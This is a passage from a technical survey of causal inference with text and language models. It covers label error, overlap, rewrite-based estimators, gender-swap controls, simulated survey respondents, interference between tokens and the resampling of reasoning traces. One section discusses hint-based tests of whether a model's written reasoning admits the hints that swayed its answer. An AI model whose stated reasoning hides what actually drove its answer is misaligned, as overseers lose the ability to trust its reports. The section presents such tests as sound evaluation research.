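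In practice, researchers rarely know what the writer intended or the reader perceived, and rely on a classifier to label each text. Pryzant and colleagues show that wrong labels shrink the estimated effect towards zero but do not reverse its sign, as long as the labels are more accurate than chance, the attribute always helps or always hurts, and the analysis adjusts for the rest of the text. If the effect is the same for every text and 10% of the texts in each labelled group have the wrong label, the estimate is 80% of the true effect. Without adjusting for the rest of the text, the error can be arbitrarily large.

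### A text has only one value of the attribute

Adjusting for the rest of the text conflicts with the third condition, the positivity requirement from the forum example, which researchers who work on text usually call overlap. Gui and Veitch (2022) explain in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* that, given the whole text, the probability that it has the attribute is either 0 or 1. For example, an email that has already been written is either polite or rude. No polite email has a rude counterpart with identical wording, so adjusting for the whole text leaves nothing to compare.

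Gui and Veitch adjust for less than the whole text. Some parts of an email, perhaps a "please" or a "thank you", may reveal its tone without being related to any confounder, and the adjustment can leave them out. To do this without finding those parts by hand, the researcher trains a model to predict the response time from the text, with separate outputs for polite and rude emails, and records both predictions for every email. She then compares polite and rude emails that have similar pairs of predictions. She can also check whether the pair of predictions still reveals the tone, which would mean that overlap has failed.

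Any such summary of the text involves a compromise. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael bound the error that comes from leaving part of the text out:

$$|\text{bias}|^2 \le \sigma^2 \, \nu^2 \, C_Y^2 \, C_D^2.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error in predicting the outcome from the attribute and the summary, and $\nu^2$ is the average squared weight the method gives a text. The researcher chooses the constants $C_Y$ and $C_D$ to express how much the omitted part might matter. A more detailed summary usually lowers $\sigma^2$ but makes the attribute easier to guess, which raises $\nu^2$. In the simplest version, a text's weight is 1 divided by the probability of its attribute given the summary. If a script is humorous but the probability of that given its summary is only 1%, its weight is 100, and a few such scripts can dominate the estimate.

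### Rewriting a text twice

Editing avoids the overlap problem by creating the missing counterpart, but the editor may change more than the attribute being tested. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) call an ideal counterpart intractable to generate. They train reward models on approximations written by a language model. Approximations may be good enough for training, but a researcher who wants to measure an effect has to know what else the editor changed.

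RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, is a method for measuring effects with an imperfect editor. Its main estimand is an average treatment effect,

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[R(x(1)) - R(x(0))],$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, and $x(1)$ and $x(0)$ are versions of a response that differ only in whether they have the attribute. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to change the attribute and nothing else. Write $\mathrm{Re}(x, w)$ for the rewrite of $x$ with the attribute set to $w$. The obvious estimate compares each original with its rewrite:

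$$\text{single} = \begin{cases} R(\mathrm{Re}(x,1)) - R(x) & \text{if } x \text{ lacks the attribute,} \\ R(x) - R(\mathrm{Re}(x,0)) & \text{if } x \text{ has it.} \end{cases}$$

GPT-4o also corrected typos without being asked. One test changed whether a review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. A review that began "It wsa great to see" scored −7.6. The rewrite began "Great to see" and scored −5.6, but it also had no typos, so the pair doesn't show that the opening vowel lowered the score by two points.

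Reber and colleagues correct for this by asking GPT-4o to change the attribute back and comparing the two rewrites with each other:

$$\text{double} = \begin{cases} R(\mathrm{Re}(x,1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(x,1),0)) & \text{if } x \text{ lacks the attribute,} \\ R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(x,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(x,0)) & \text{if } x \text{ has it.} \end{cases}$$

The second rewrite started with a vowel again, still had no typos and scored −5.6, so the estimated effect for this review was zero.

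An invented example shows how the errors add up over a dataset. Suppose every review contains typos and 80% of the reviews are negative. A negative review with typos scores 0, positive sentiment adds 1.0, and fixing the typos adds 0.5.

| | Negative original (80%) | Positive original (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the original | 0 | 1.0 |
| Score of the rewrite | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Score of the rewrite of the rewrite | 0.5 | 1.5 |
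| Effect from single rewrites | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Effect from double rewrites | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 |

Single rewrites give an average effect of 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3, while double rewrites give the correct 1.0. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the single-rewrite errors would cancel, and the average would be right even though the estimate for each review was wrong. Comparing the unedited reviews would also have given 1.0, because typos are equally common in both groups, so the bias in this dataset comes from the edit.

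Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. First, the unwanted changes must come from the same distribution whichever direction the rewrite changes the attribute. Second, the score must be the sum of two parts, one that depends on the attribute and the features that rewriting leaves alone, and one that depends on the features it may alter. The second part then has the same average in both rewrites, so it cancels on average when one score is subtracted from the other. They present these assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can work at all.

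The cancellation fails if the editor's unwanted changes differ between making a review positive and making it negative. If GPT-4o added an enthusiastic closing line worth 0.2 whenever it made a review positive, and the researcher did not count that line as part of sentiment, the double-rewrite estimate would be 1.2. The cancellation also fails if repairs accumulate. Suppose each rewrite fixes half of the remaining typos, so the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.125. Double rewrites then give 0.875 for the negative originals and 1.125 for the positive ones. The average is 0.925, which is still closer to the true effect than the 1.15 from single rewrites.

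If the second assumption fails, double rewrites estimate a different effect from the intended one. Suppose every review in a dataset has typos, and sentiment has an effect of 0.6 in reviews with typos but 1.0 in clean ones. Double rewrites would measure the 1.0. Some texts also lack the attribute being changed. One response in Reber and colleagues' data asked whether the user wanted clothes folded to the same size or perfectly square. After a rewrite to positive and back to negative, it asked about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". The researchers looked for such cases by reading samples.

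In the vowel experiment, the researchers took reviews that started with a vowel and added typos to more and more of their words. The simple comparison and the single rewrites both showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. Another test replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and measured the effect of review length, an effect that should also be close to zero. As the researchers made long reviews more likely to be positive, the simple comparison changed sharply and the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, but RATE's estimate did not change. Because the correct answer in both tests was about zero, a method that missed every effect would also have passed. A third test, on helpfulness, partly addresses this problem. RATE found an effect that stayed nearly constant as the researchers made helpful responses more likely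 to be complex, although the true size of that effect is unknown.

On leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. The developers of one of these models had tried to reduce an earlier model's preference for long responses. RATE estimated a smaller reduction than the simple comparison did, and its estimates suggest the developers may also have introduced a penalty for complexity. Much of the "length bias" that researchers report in reward models may therefore come from the datasets used to measure it.

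### What else changes when a patient's gender changes

A changed answer after a gender swap is not necessarily evidence of gender bias, even though the swap seems a much cleaner edit than a change of sentiment. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) replaced "he" with "she" and "male" with "female", leaving every other word alone, in 919 diagnostic questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. Questions in which gender was clinically relevant had already been removed. A small, 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 model changed its answer 14.9% of the time after the swap. It changed its answer 14.1% of the time when one sentence in each question was paraphrased instead, which changed about as many tokens. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

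Yang and colleagues explain this with the second half of SUTVA, the condition about versions of a treatment. Epidemiologists also call this condition treatment variation irrelevance. A prompt can indicate that a patient is female through pronouns, a first name or the line "patient gender: female". If these produce different diagnoses, "the effect of gender" has no single value. Every edit is therefore a compound treatment that combines the new gender with the particular words that convey it.

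Wording and formatting alone can change a model's answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, cites studies in which extra spaces, different punctuation or reordered examples changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. It also cites a study in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's apparent moral preferences.

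Apart from any randomness in sampling, the 14.9% is still a real effect of the edits, but the experiment does not identify the part that belongs to gender. Yang and colleagues propose to measure how much more a targeted edit changes the output than a harmless edit does. For each prompt $p_i$, they take the targeted edit $p_i'$ and a paraphrase $p_i''$ and compute

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i''),$$

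where $d$ is the distance between the model's answer probabilities for two prompts. They then test whether the average of $\Delta_i$ is greater than zero. One of their distances, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. It registers a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, which a count of changed answers would miss.

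They used this test to re-examine MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions. The MedPerturb paper had reported that changes of gender and style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. They ran 120 tests, covering every combination of four kinds of edit, three questions about treatment, five measures and two Llama models. Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests. All five involved the smaller model and an edit that added colourful language, such as exclamations and "very". Neither swapping nor removing gender had a significant effect.

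A test this strict might fail to detect any effect, so Yang and colleagues checked it on edits whose effects they could predict. When the question was "Is this patient male?", the gender swap changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger model's, far more than the paraphrases did. Making the patient one year older had almost no effect on the answers to the same question.

The test also found bias in a setting where researchers expected it. Two Qwen models classified the subjects of professional biographies as professors or nurses. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 compared with a paraphrase, a drop of roughly 40% in the odds. The effect was highly statistically significant, with 4,472 biographies in the main sample, but it rarely changed the answer because the models' log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 from one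 biography to another. The larger model's answer changed only 0.7 percentage points more often after the gender edit than after a paraphrase.

### Whether a paraphrase is the right control

The control prompt has to be edited too, which is why researchers use a paraphrase. The comparison then leaves out the effects of editing itself, just as giving the control group a placebo leaves out the effects of taking a pill. The size of the edit also matters. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of paraphrased tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% on one question and from 5% to 13% on another.

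Edits appear to have an effect more often when the control is weaker. In MedPerturb, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling of the same prompt did in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. The two tests use different statistics, so the paraphrases may not account for the whole drop from 14 to 2. In a dataset about pain medication, the old model GPT-2 Large seemed more likely to deny treatment to Asian patients than to white ones when the control was an irrelevant sentence at the start of the prompt. The difference disappeared when the control was a matched paraphrase.

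A paraphrase may change the meaning, though, and in medicine small differences in wording can matter. One patient in MedPerturb described a "somewhat intense" ache after sneezing. The matched paraphrase changed one token out of 58, making the ache "fairly intense". A doctor could reasonably react to that change, whereas the researchers chose questions in which gender should make no difference. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, such paraphrases make the test too strict, and a gender effect that it misses may still exist. The test was also more likely to miss an effect because 100 descriptions give little statistical power.

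Large edits are hard to match with paraphrases of the same size. Among edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the intended size, and the rest all changed too little. This could have exaggerated the one effect in MedPerturb that survived, that of colourful language. For the gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases were close enough in size, but the changes could still fall in different places. The MedQA paraphrases changed words in a single sentence, while a gender swap can change pronouns throughout a text. This difference matters because the effect of a word depends on the words around it.

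A more basic limit of comparing the sizes of changes is that it ignores their direction. Suppose that making the patient female lowers the log-odds of treatment by 0.5 in every case, while a paraphrase raises them by 0.5 in half of the cases and lowers them by the same amount in the rest. A test that compares sizes finds no difference between the two edits, even though only the gender swap systematically disadvantages women. The occupation experiment avoided this problem because its strongest evidence came from a regression that accounted for direction.

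The reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people, did not use that regression. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 across 70 scenarios. In the 14 demographic comparisons, no demographic edit changed the output significantly more than a paraphrase did. This is evidence against the claim that these models are unusually sensitive to demographics, but it does not show whether demographic edits push decisions in a more consistent direction than paraphrases do.

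The larger model in the MedQA experiment is another reason not to conclude from the results that gender has no specific effect on language models' answers. This model, with 70 billion parameters, changed its answer for 7.4% of the gender swaps and 6.0% of the paraphrases, a small but significant difference (p = 0.038). It was less sensitive to both edits than the 8-billion-parameter model, which makes an effect specific to gender easier to distinguish from the effect of rewording.

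Researchers can also address the versions problem by conveying gender in several ways, such as pronouns, names and explicit labels, and checking whether the effect stays the same. Agreement across these versions would make it more plausible that gender causes the effect. A strong claim about bias needs this check as well as a paraphrase baseline, which shows that the effect is larger than one would expect from rewording.

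The same question comes up when researchers compare a model before and after training. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that standard alignment training made responses better overall but widened the gap in quality between responses to matched prompts that differed in demographics. Scoring paraphrased pairs before and after the same training would show how much of the widening reflects greater sensitivity to wording in general.

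### Hints that test stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers use edited prompts to check whether this reasoning reports what influenced the answer. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". As *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual scoring, a model that switches to the hinted answer counts as faithful if its reasoning mentions the hint and as unfaithful if it does not. (The paper itself argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.)

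This scoring assumes that the hint caused the switch. Some studies measure switches against a baseline without a hint. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), for example, compares answers to medical questions with and without an added line that names the correct option or a wrong one. The comparison shows that adding the line changed the answer, but an irrelevant line might sometimes have changed it too.

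Suppose an irrelevant sentence changes 15% of answers on questions with four options, and the new answers are spread evenly over the other three. Any particular option then gains 5% of the answers by accident. If a hint moves 20% of the answers to the hinted option, about a quarter of those switches might have happened anyway. Reasoning that leaves out the hint would be accurate in those cases, but the study would count it as unfaithful. An advantage of a hint over a gender swap is that researchers can predict which answer it should favor. Testing similar sentences that name a different option, or none, would show how many switches depend on the hint's content.

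Hints also vary in type and wording. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses six kinds, including a professor's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata and a claim to have obtained the answer through unauthorised access. All six point to the same wrong answer for a given question, which makes them easier to compare. The paper notes that its wording is more explicit than an earlier study's, which may have raised both the share of answers that the hints influenced and the share of responses that mentioned them. A faithfulness rate therefore applies to a particular set of hints as well as to a particular model.

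*Thought Branches* (2025) treats the outcome as a distribution of answers. It resamples the model's reasoning from different points to find where a hint has its effect, since the hint might change an early sentence about how to frame the question or slightly bias many steps. This uses more of the evidence than checking whether a single answer switched, but it still needs a control for the words the hint adds.

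### When a changed price changes the rest of the market

Even a perfectly worded edit can change more than the researcher intends, because a model fills in what the prompt leaves out. The problem is clearest when researchers use language models to simulate people. For example, a company might ask a model to play a customer, vary a product's price in the prompt, and measure how demand changes.

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, varied the prices of 40 grocery products in prompts to GPT-4o mini, testing each at 11 prices from zero to twice the normal price. They asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had not specified. When the product's price went up, so did the prices the model gave for the customer's previous purchase and for a competing product. These prices do rise together in real shops, but an experiment on the product's price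 should hold the other two fixed, and the previous purchase happened before anyone set the new price.

The simulated demand was implausible. As the price rose, the simulated customers became more willing to buy and then less willing, even when prices of zero were excluded. When about 1,000 people answered similar questions, their willingness to buy fell steadily as the price rose. If a higher price also implies a more expensive shop and more expensive competitors, then changing the price doesn't test the effect of price alone.

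Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous prompt. "The product is priced at $5" could mean that somebody set the price to $5, which calls for $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(T = 5))$, or that the price happened to be $5, which calls for $P(Y \mid T = 5)$. Models learn mainly from text about a world in which prices are not random, so they tend to answer according to the second reading. An answer that is right under one reading will be wrong under the other, however capable the model is.

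*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about simulated users of AI agents. Let $L$ be the traits that the prompt specifies, $X$ the user's full set of traits and $A$ the agent they talk to. A randomised trial compares agents over the same population, $P(X \mid L)$, but a simulation draws its users from $P(X \mid A, L)$, which can differ between agents. For instance, if the prompt specifies only a 30-year-old man, a health coach that uses technical language may lead the model to play a serious athlete, while a coach that speaks in general terms may lead it to play someone less active. If one coach gets better ratings, that may be because its user is easier to please.

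One suggested check is to compare traits that the treatment cannot affect, which epidemiologists call negative control outcomes. For example, a simulated user's race cannot depend on which coach they talked to, so if race differs between the two conditions by more than chance would explain, the conditions contain different kinds of people. The check works only if the chosen trait is related to the traits that influence the outcome. Finding no difference in an unrelated trait is little evidence that the conditions are comparable.

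A comparison between treatment and control can work even if the model doesn't simulate each person accurately. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) sets out a condition, proposed by Perkowski, under which errors specific to each simulated person cancel between treatment and control. As in RATE, the errors cancel only if the simulation favours neither side of the comparison. Realistic responses are not evidence that the simulation meets this requirement. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) measured both properties on the same simulated people and found that they diverged.

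Specifying more in the prompt leaves the model less to fill in, but the added details can themselves distort its responses. Adding demographic details improved Gui and Toubia's demand curves somewhat. But when the prompt also stated a fixed price for Coca-Cola's competitor, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers are less attentive and care about things besides price. Mentioning the competitor's price led the simulated customers to give it far too much weight, a distortion that consumer researchers call focalism. A statistician can adjust for a variable in data from a forum or a clinic without affecting the people involved, but an adjustment made in a prompt becomes part of the treatment. When Gui and Toubia gradually increased the number of traits given to the simulated customers from 14 to 30, the error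 fell and then rose.

Lin, Yun and colleagues likewise found that adding traits closely tied to the treatment and the outcome reduced the bias. Adding less relevant traits helped inconsistently and sometimes increased the bias.

Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment. Their revised prompt states that the price is random, gives its range and explains that the customer does not know this. Predictions improved for every model they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between predicted and actual purchase probabilities fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still large. Training the model on the human survey data reduced the gap to 13 points with the original prompt and 11 with the revised one. The revised prompt also gives the model the role of an expert who predicts what customers do, whereas the original gave it the role of a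 customer. Some of the improvement may come from this new role, and separating the two effects would take a prompt that changes only the role or only the information about the experiment.

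## Interference between tokens and the choice of unit

The unit of an experiment is whatever receives a treatment and has an outcome, such as a patient in a drug trial or a post in the forum example. In an experiment on a language model, the unit could be a token, a sentence or a whole prompt. The no-interference half of SUTVA can hold for one choice of unit but not for another.

Forastiere, Mealli and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Causal Effects Under Interference Using Bayesian Generalized Propensity Scores*, give the condition in symbols. Let $\mathbf{Z}$ be the list of treatments that all the units receive, and $Z_i$ the treatment of unit $i$. Then for any two such lists,

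$$\text{if } Z_i = Z_i' \text{, then } Y_i(\mathbf{Z}) = Y_i(\mathbf{Z}').$$

Here $Y_i(\mathbf{Z})$ is the outcome that unit $i$ would have under the whole list.

### Tokens and prompts as units

Suppose a researcher takes tokens as the units. The treatment is the word at a position, and the outcome is the activation there. In a transformer, the activation at position $i$ depends on all the tokens up to that point:

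$$h_i = f(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_i).$$

Changing the third token therefore generally changes the activations at the fourth position and every later one, even though the tokens there are unchanged. It doesn't affect the first two positions, because attention doesn't draw on later tokens. GPT-2 small can complete the Mary and John sentence only because this interference makes the activations at the last word depend on the names before it.

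Interference also increases the number of potential outcomes. If each position in a 20-token sentence could hold either of two words, the last position would have two potential outcomes under SUTVA, one for each word it could hold, but $2^{20}$, or about a million, without SUTVA.

If the unit is a whole prompt, and the researcher sends each prompt in a separate, stateless call, where the model carries nothing over from other calls, then the words of one prompt cannot affect the output for another, and SUTVA can hold. The words within a prompt still depend on each other as much as before, but this dependence is now an interaction between parts of a single unit's treatment. Every version of the prompt has a well-defined outcome, and the effect of changing one word varies with the rest of the prompt.

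Separate prompts can belong to the same unit. If a researcher asks ten questions in one conversation, the model's context for each later question includes the earlier questions and its answers to them. The questions interfere with one another, so the natural unit is the conversation.

(Interpretability researchers also use "interference" for overlap between features, which Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, measure as the cosine between two features' directions. That is a fact about a model's geometry and has nothing to do with units.)

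### An average effect that describes neither sentence

In an invented example, a model reads a one-line film review and outputs the log-odds that the review is positive.

| | "good" | "bad" | Effect of swapping "good" for "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without "not" | +2.0 | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| With "not" | −1.5 | +0.8 | +2.3 |

The swap makes a plain review much more negative (−4.0) and a negated one more positive (+2.3). The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 2.3 − (−4.0) = 6.3. With equal numbers of plain and negated reviews, the average effect is −0.85, which describes neither kind of review and makes "bad" look like a slightly negative word.

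The average also depends on how often "not" occurs. If it occurred in 10% of the reviews, the average effect would be −3.37, and if it occurred in about 63%, the average would be close to zero. Two researchers could test the same model on the same swap and report very different effects because they used different reviews.

The simplest remedy is to treat the whole sentence as the unit and report all four outcomes. The drawback is that the effect of "bad" is then defined only for a given sentence.

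A researcher who wants to keep the word as the unit can define separate effects for a unit's own treatment and for its neighbours'. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort, 2025) gives the example of a school that assigns some students to a programme that promotes volunteering. A student may be in the programme, have a friend in it, both or neither, and these four conditions are called exposures. The film reviews have the same structure if the adjective is the unit, changing "good" to "bad" is its own treatment, and inserting "not" is its neighbour's treatment. Changing "good" to "bad" then has a direct effect of −4.0, and changing "good" to "not good" has a spillover effect of −3.5.

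This works only if the four exposures capture everything that matters. A review could also say "hardly good" or "good, if you are asleep", and "good without 'not'" would then cover several outcomes. Aronow and colleagues handle such cases by averaging. For each unit and each exposure $d$, they define an expected potential outcome,

$$\bar{y}_i(d) = \mathbb{E}[\,y_i(\mathbf{Z}) \mid D_i = d\,],$$

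where $D_i$ is the unit's exposure and the average runs over all the assignments that the experiment could have produced. This quantity has a definite value under any form of interference, provided that the researcher knows the probability of each assignment. But the value belongs to that experiment. The −0.85 is a contrast of this kind, with "good" and "bad" as the exposures and a coin flip for "not", and a different rule for inserting "not" would have given a different number.

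The remaining option is to change several tokens together. Changing "good" to "not bad" has an effect of −1.2, while the effects of the two separate changes add up to −7.5. The difference is again the interaction of 6.3, which could not have been found by changing the "good" prompt one word at a time. But testing every combination soon requires many prompts, since ten words with two options each make 1,024.

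### A trial with 320 separate calls

Few experiments on language models state which unit they assume. An exception is a randomised trial from August, *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026). Panossian had two OpenAI models turn five verbal theories into small programs. Half of the prompts presented the theory as connected prose and half as labelled instructions about what to hold fixed and what to change. Panossian tested whether the labelled format would make the two models' programs behave more alike.

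Panossian grouped the trial's 320 calls into 32 slots of ten, one for each combination of model and theory, and gave every call in a slot the same format. The treated unit had to be the slot rather than the call because the outcome was the similarity between programs from different models, which a single call does not have. The slots came in 16 pairs, and a random bit decided which slot of each pair got the labelled format. The experiment therefore had 16 independent random assignments, and treating the 320 calls as independent assignments would have greatly overstated the precision of the results.

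Before the trial, Panossian registered both halves of SUTVA as assumptions. The first, no interference, is that a slot's programs depend only on that slot's format. The second is that each format is an identical template wherever it appears. The argument for the first was that every call was stateless and shared no memory with the others. The paper adds that the trial's data cannot be used to test either assumption. Readers have to judge them from how the calls were made, and the first would be false if the provider had passed information between calls.

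The labelled format did not have the predicted effect. Only 19 of 108 registered checks passed, and matching a program to the other model's program for the same theory succeeded no more often than chance. One measure of similarity did improve clearly in one of the two planned analyses, but much less in the other.

### Subwords that contain other subwords

Interference can also arise before a model receives any prompt. A tokeniser splits text into tokens, and its vocabulary is the list of words and pieces of words (subwords) it can use. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model receives it as one token, and otherwise as two, such as "he" and "llo". In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) asked how much including a subword in the vocabulary changes the probability that the trained model gives to the same characters. The unit is the subword, the treatment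 is its inclusion, and the outcome is the average log-probability of its characters across contexts.

Comparing subwords in a tokeniser's vocabulary with those left out would be misleading, because tokenisers include the more common ones and frequency is therefore a confounder. The researchers instead used the way tokenisers build their vocabularies. A common method starts from single characters and repeatedly adds the most frequent adjacent pair, until the vocabulary reaches a size fixed in advance, such as 32,000. Subwords that were only just included should resemble those that were only just excluded. If log-probability would otherwise vary smoothly with a subword's place in the ranking, a jump at the cutoff is the effect of inclusion. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

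In a model with 57 million parameters, the jump was 2.88 on the natural-log scale, so inclusion made the characters about 17 times more probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, it was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. A model that had learned the distribution of text perfectly would show no jump, but the effect grew during training after an early drop.

The design requires SUTVA, and Lesci and colleagues point out that overlapping subwords violate it. When "hello" is added to the vocabulary, the "he" in "hello" is no longer a separate token, which changes the contexts in which the model learns "he". They therefore excluded any subword that was part of a larger one in the vocabulary. This removes the most direct interference but probably not all of it, because the whole vocabulary shares one set of weights and each added subword may slightly change what the model learns about the others.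 The exclusion also narrows the estimand to subwords near the cutoff that are not part of a larger one.

### Patching positions singly and together

Interactions within a prompt also affect experiments on activations. A study from June 2026, Wang's *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, used prompts that give a familiar word a new meaning, such as "In this game, small means big", and then ask for a synonym of "small". The answer should be "big", but the usual meaning favours "tiny". In a neutral version of the prompt, a word with few associations replaces "small" in both places. The outcome is the logit difference between "big" and "tiny", which is lower in the original prompt than in the neutral one. (The paper calls this reduction interference too, after the Stroop effect in psychology, in which people are slow to name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour.)

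Wang patched activations from the neutral run into the original run at three positions: the word being defined, the word "big" in the definition, and the later query word. The results take the form of a recovery score,

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{original}}}{M_{\text{neutral}} - M_{\text{original}}},$$

where $M$ is the logit difference. A score of 1 means that the patch restored everything the familiar meaning had taken away, 0 means that it changed nothing, and a negative score means that it made matters worse.

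| Model and layer | Defined word alone | Query word alone | Sum of the two | Both together | All three positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 3 | −2.46 | −2.35 | −4.81 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT, layer 3 | −3.33 | −1.20 | −4.53 | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| OLMo-1B, layer 2 | −0.02 | −0.58 | −0.60 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 1.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-IT, layer 15 | −0.09 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.92 |

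Someone who patched Qwen2.5-1.5B one position at a time would have concluded that the neutral activations were harmful at both words, but the same two patches together recovered 89% of the loss. Wang notes that a patch in an early layer is almost the same as replacing the word itself, which probably explains the difference. Patching only the defined word then resembles a prompt that defines "item" as "big" and asks for a synonym of "small". The definition no longer applies to the question, so "tiny" is a sensible answer.

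In the two models patched at later layers, the sums were closer to the joint effects. By those layers, attention may already have carried information about each word to other positions. But the models differed as well as the layers, so we cannot conclude from the table that the layer is responsible.

The effect of patching the word "big" in the definition depends on the other patches. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, patching it alone had almost no effect (0.03), but adding it to the other two patches raised recovery from 0.89 to 0.99. When its activation came from a different item, recovery fell in all 142 cases across the five models, and average recovery in Qwen2.5-1.5B dropped to −4.26. The other items usually had a different word in that place, so the swap may have brought in the wrong answer. The drop therefore does not establish that the activation links "big" to the word it defines.

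The evidence that patching three positions works better than patching two is weaker than the evidence that single patches fail in the early layers. For each model, Wang chose the layer where the three-position patch did best. On items not used for that choice, the three-position patch still beat the best pair by 0.11 to 0.39 on average. But when each combination was patched at its own best layer, patching only the defined word and the query word also recovered much of the loss. This happened near the input, where patching both positions is close to replacing both words.

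### When the model's output becomes its input

When a language model writes out its reasoning, each token it samples becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow. Each sentence is thus an outcome of the text before it and part of the treatment for the text after it. When researchers change a sentence to test how much it matters for the final answer, the result depends on what happens to the later text.

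Suppose a model's reasoning contains a plan ("convert the number to decimal") and, further down, the calculation. With the plan in place, the model goes on to do the calculation 90% of the time, and without it 10% of the time. Its answer is right 95% of the time after the calculation and 5% of the time without it. There are at least three ways to measure the effect of the plan on accuracy:

- Delete the plan but keep the rest of the text. The calculation is still there, so accuracy stays at 95% and the effect is zero.
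- Stop the model just after the point where the plan appears and make it answer at once. It has not done the calculation in either case, so accuracy is 5% with or without the plan and the effect is again zero.
- Replace the plan and let the model write everything after it afresh. Accuracy is 86% with the plan and 14% without it, an effect of 72 percentage points.

All three numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. Editing a sentence while keeping the later text measures the sentence's direct effect. Resampling from the sentence onward measures its total effect, including the effect of everything it leads the model to write.

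Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared forced answers with resampling in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They used 20 reasoning traces on ten hard mathematics problems and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. To measure the importance of a sentence $S_i$, they resampled from that point, kept the continuations whose new sentence $T_i$ had a different meaning, and compared the distributions of final answers:

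$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $A$ is the answer when the original sentence stays, and $A'$ is the answer after resampling. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

Forced answers gave the most weight to sentences containing calculations, while resampling gave more weight to sentences that stated plans or expressed doubt, such as "Wait". In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits times four bits makes 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In its thirteenth sentence it set out to convert the number to decimal, which led it to the right answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence, but forced answers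 missed it, as they would miss the plan in the invented example.

Bogdan and colleagues also tried to isolate direct effects by blocking all later attention to a sentence and measuring how the model's predictions changed for each later sentence. These effects correlated only weakly with those measured by resampling, at 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some difference is expected, since blocking is meant to measure direct effects and resampling measures total ones. But noise in the resampling and the unnatural state that blocking creates could also lower the correlation, so it can't be used to estimate how much of a typical sentence's influence is indirect.

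Resampling works poorly for sentences that the earlier text almost determines. If nearly every continuation contains the same calculation, there are few alternatives to compare it with, and the estimate becomes unreliable. A low score for such a sentence does not mean that the calculation is unnecessary.

### Handwritten sentences and resampled ones

Even if the model rewrites everything after a change, the result depends on where the new sentence comes from. Let $q(s)$ be the probability that the replacement is the sentence $s$. The experiment then measures

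$$\sum_s q(s)\, P(A \mid S_1, \dots, S_{i-1}, s).$$

In an edit, the researcher chooses $q$. In resampling, $q$ is the model's own distribution over next sentences, limited to those with the required meaning. The other factor is the same in both cases, because a transformer computes the same activations for the same text no matter who wrote it. Any difference between the two methods must therefore come from which sentences they use.

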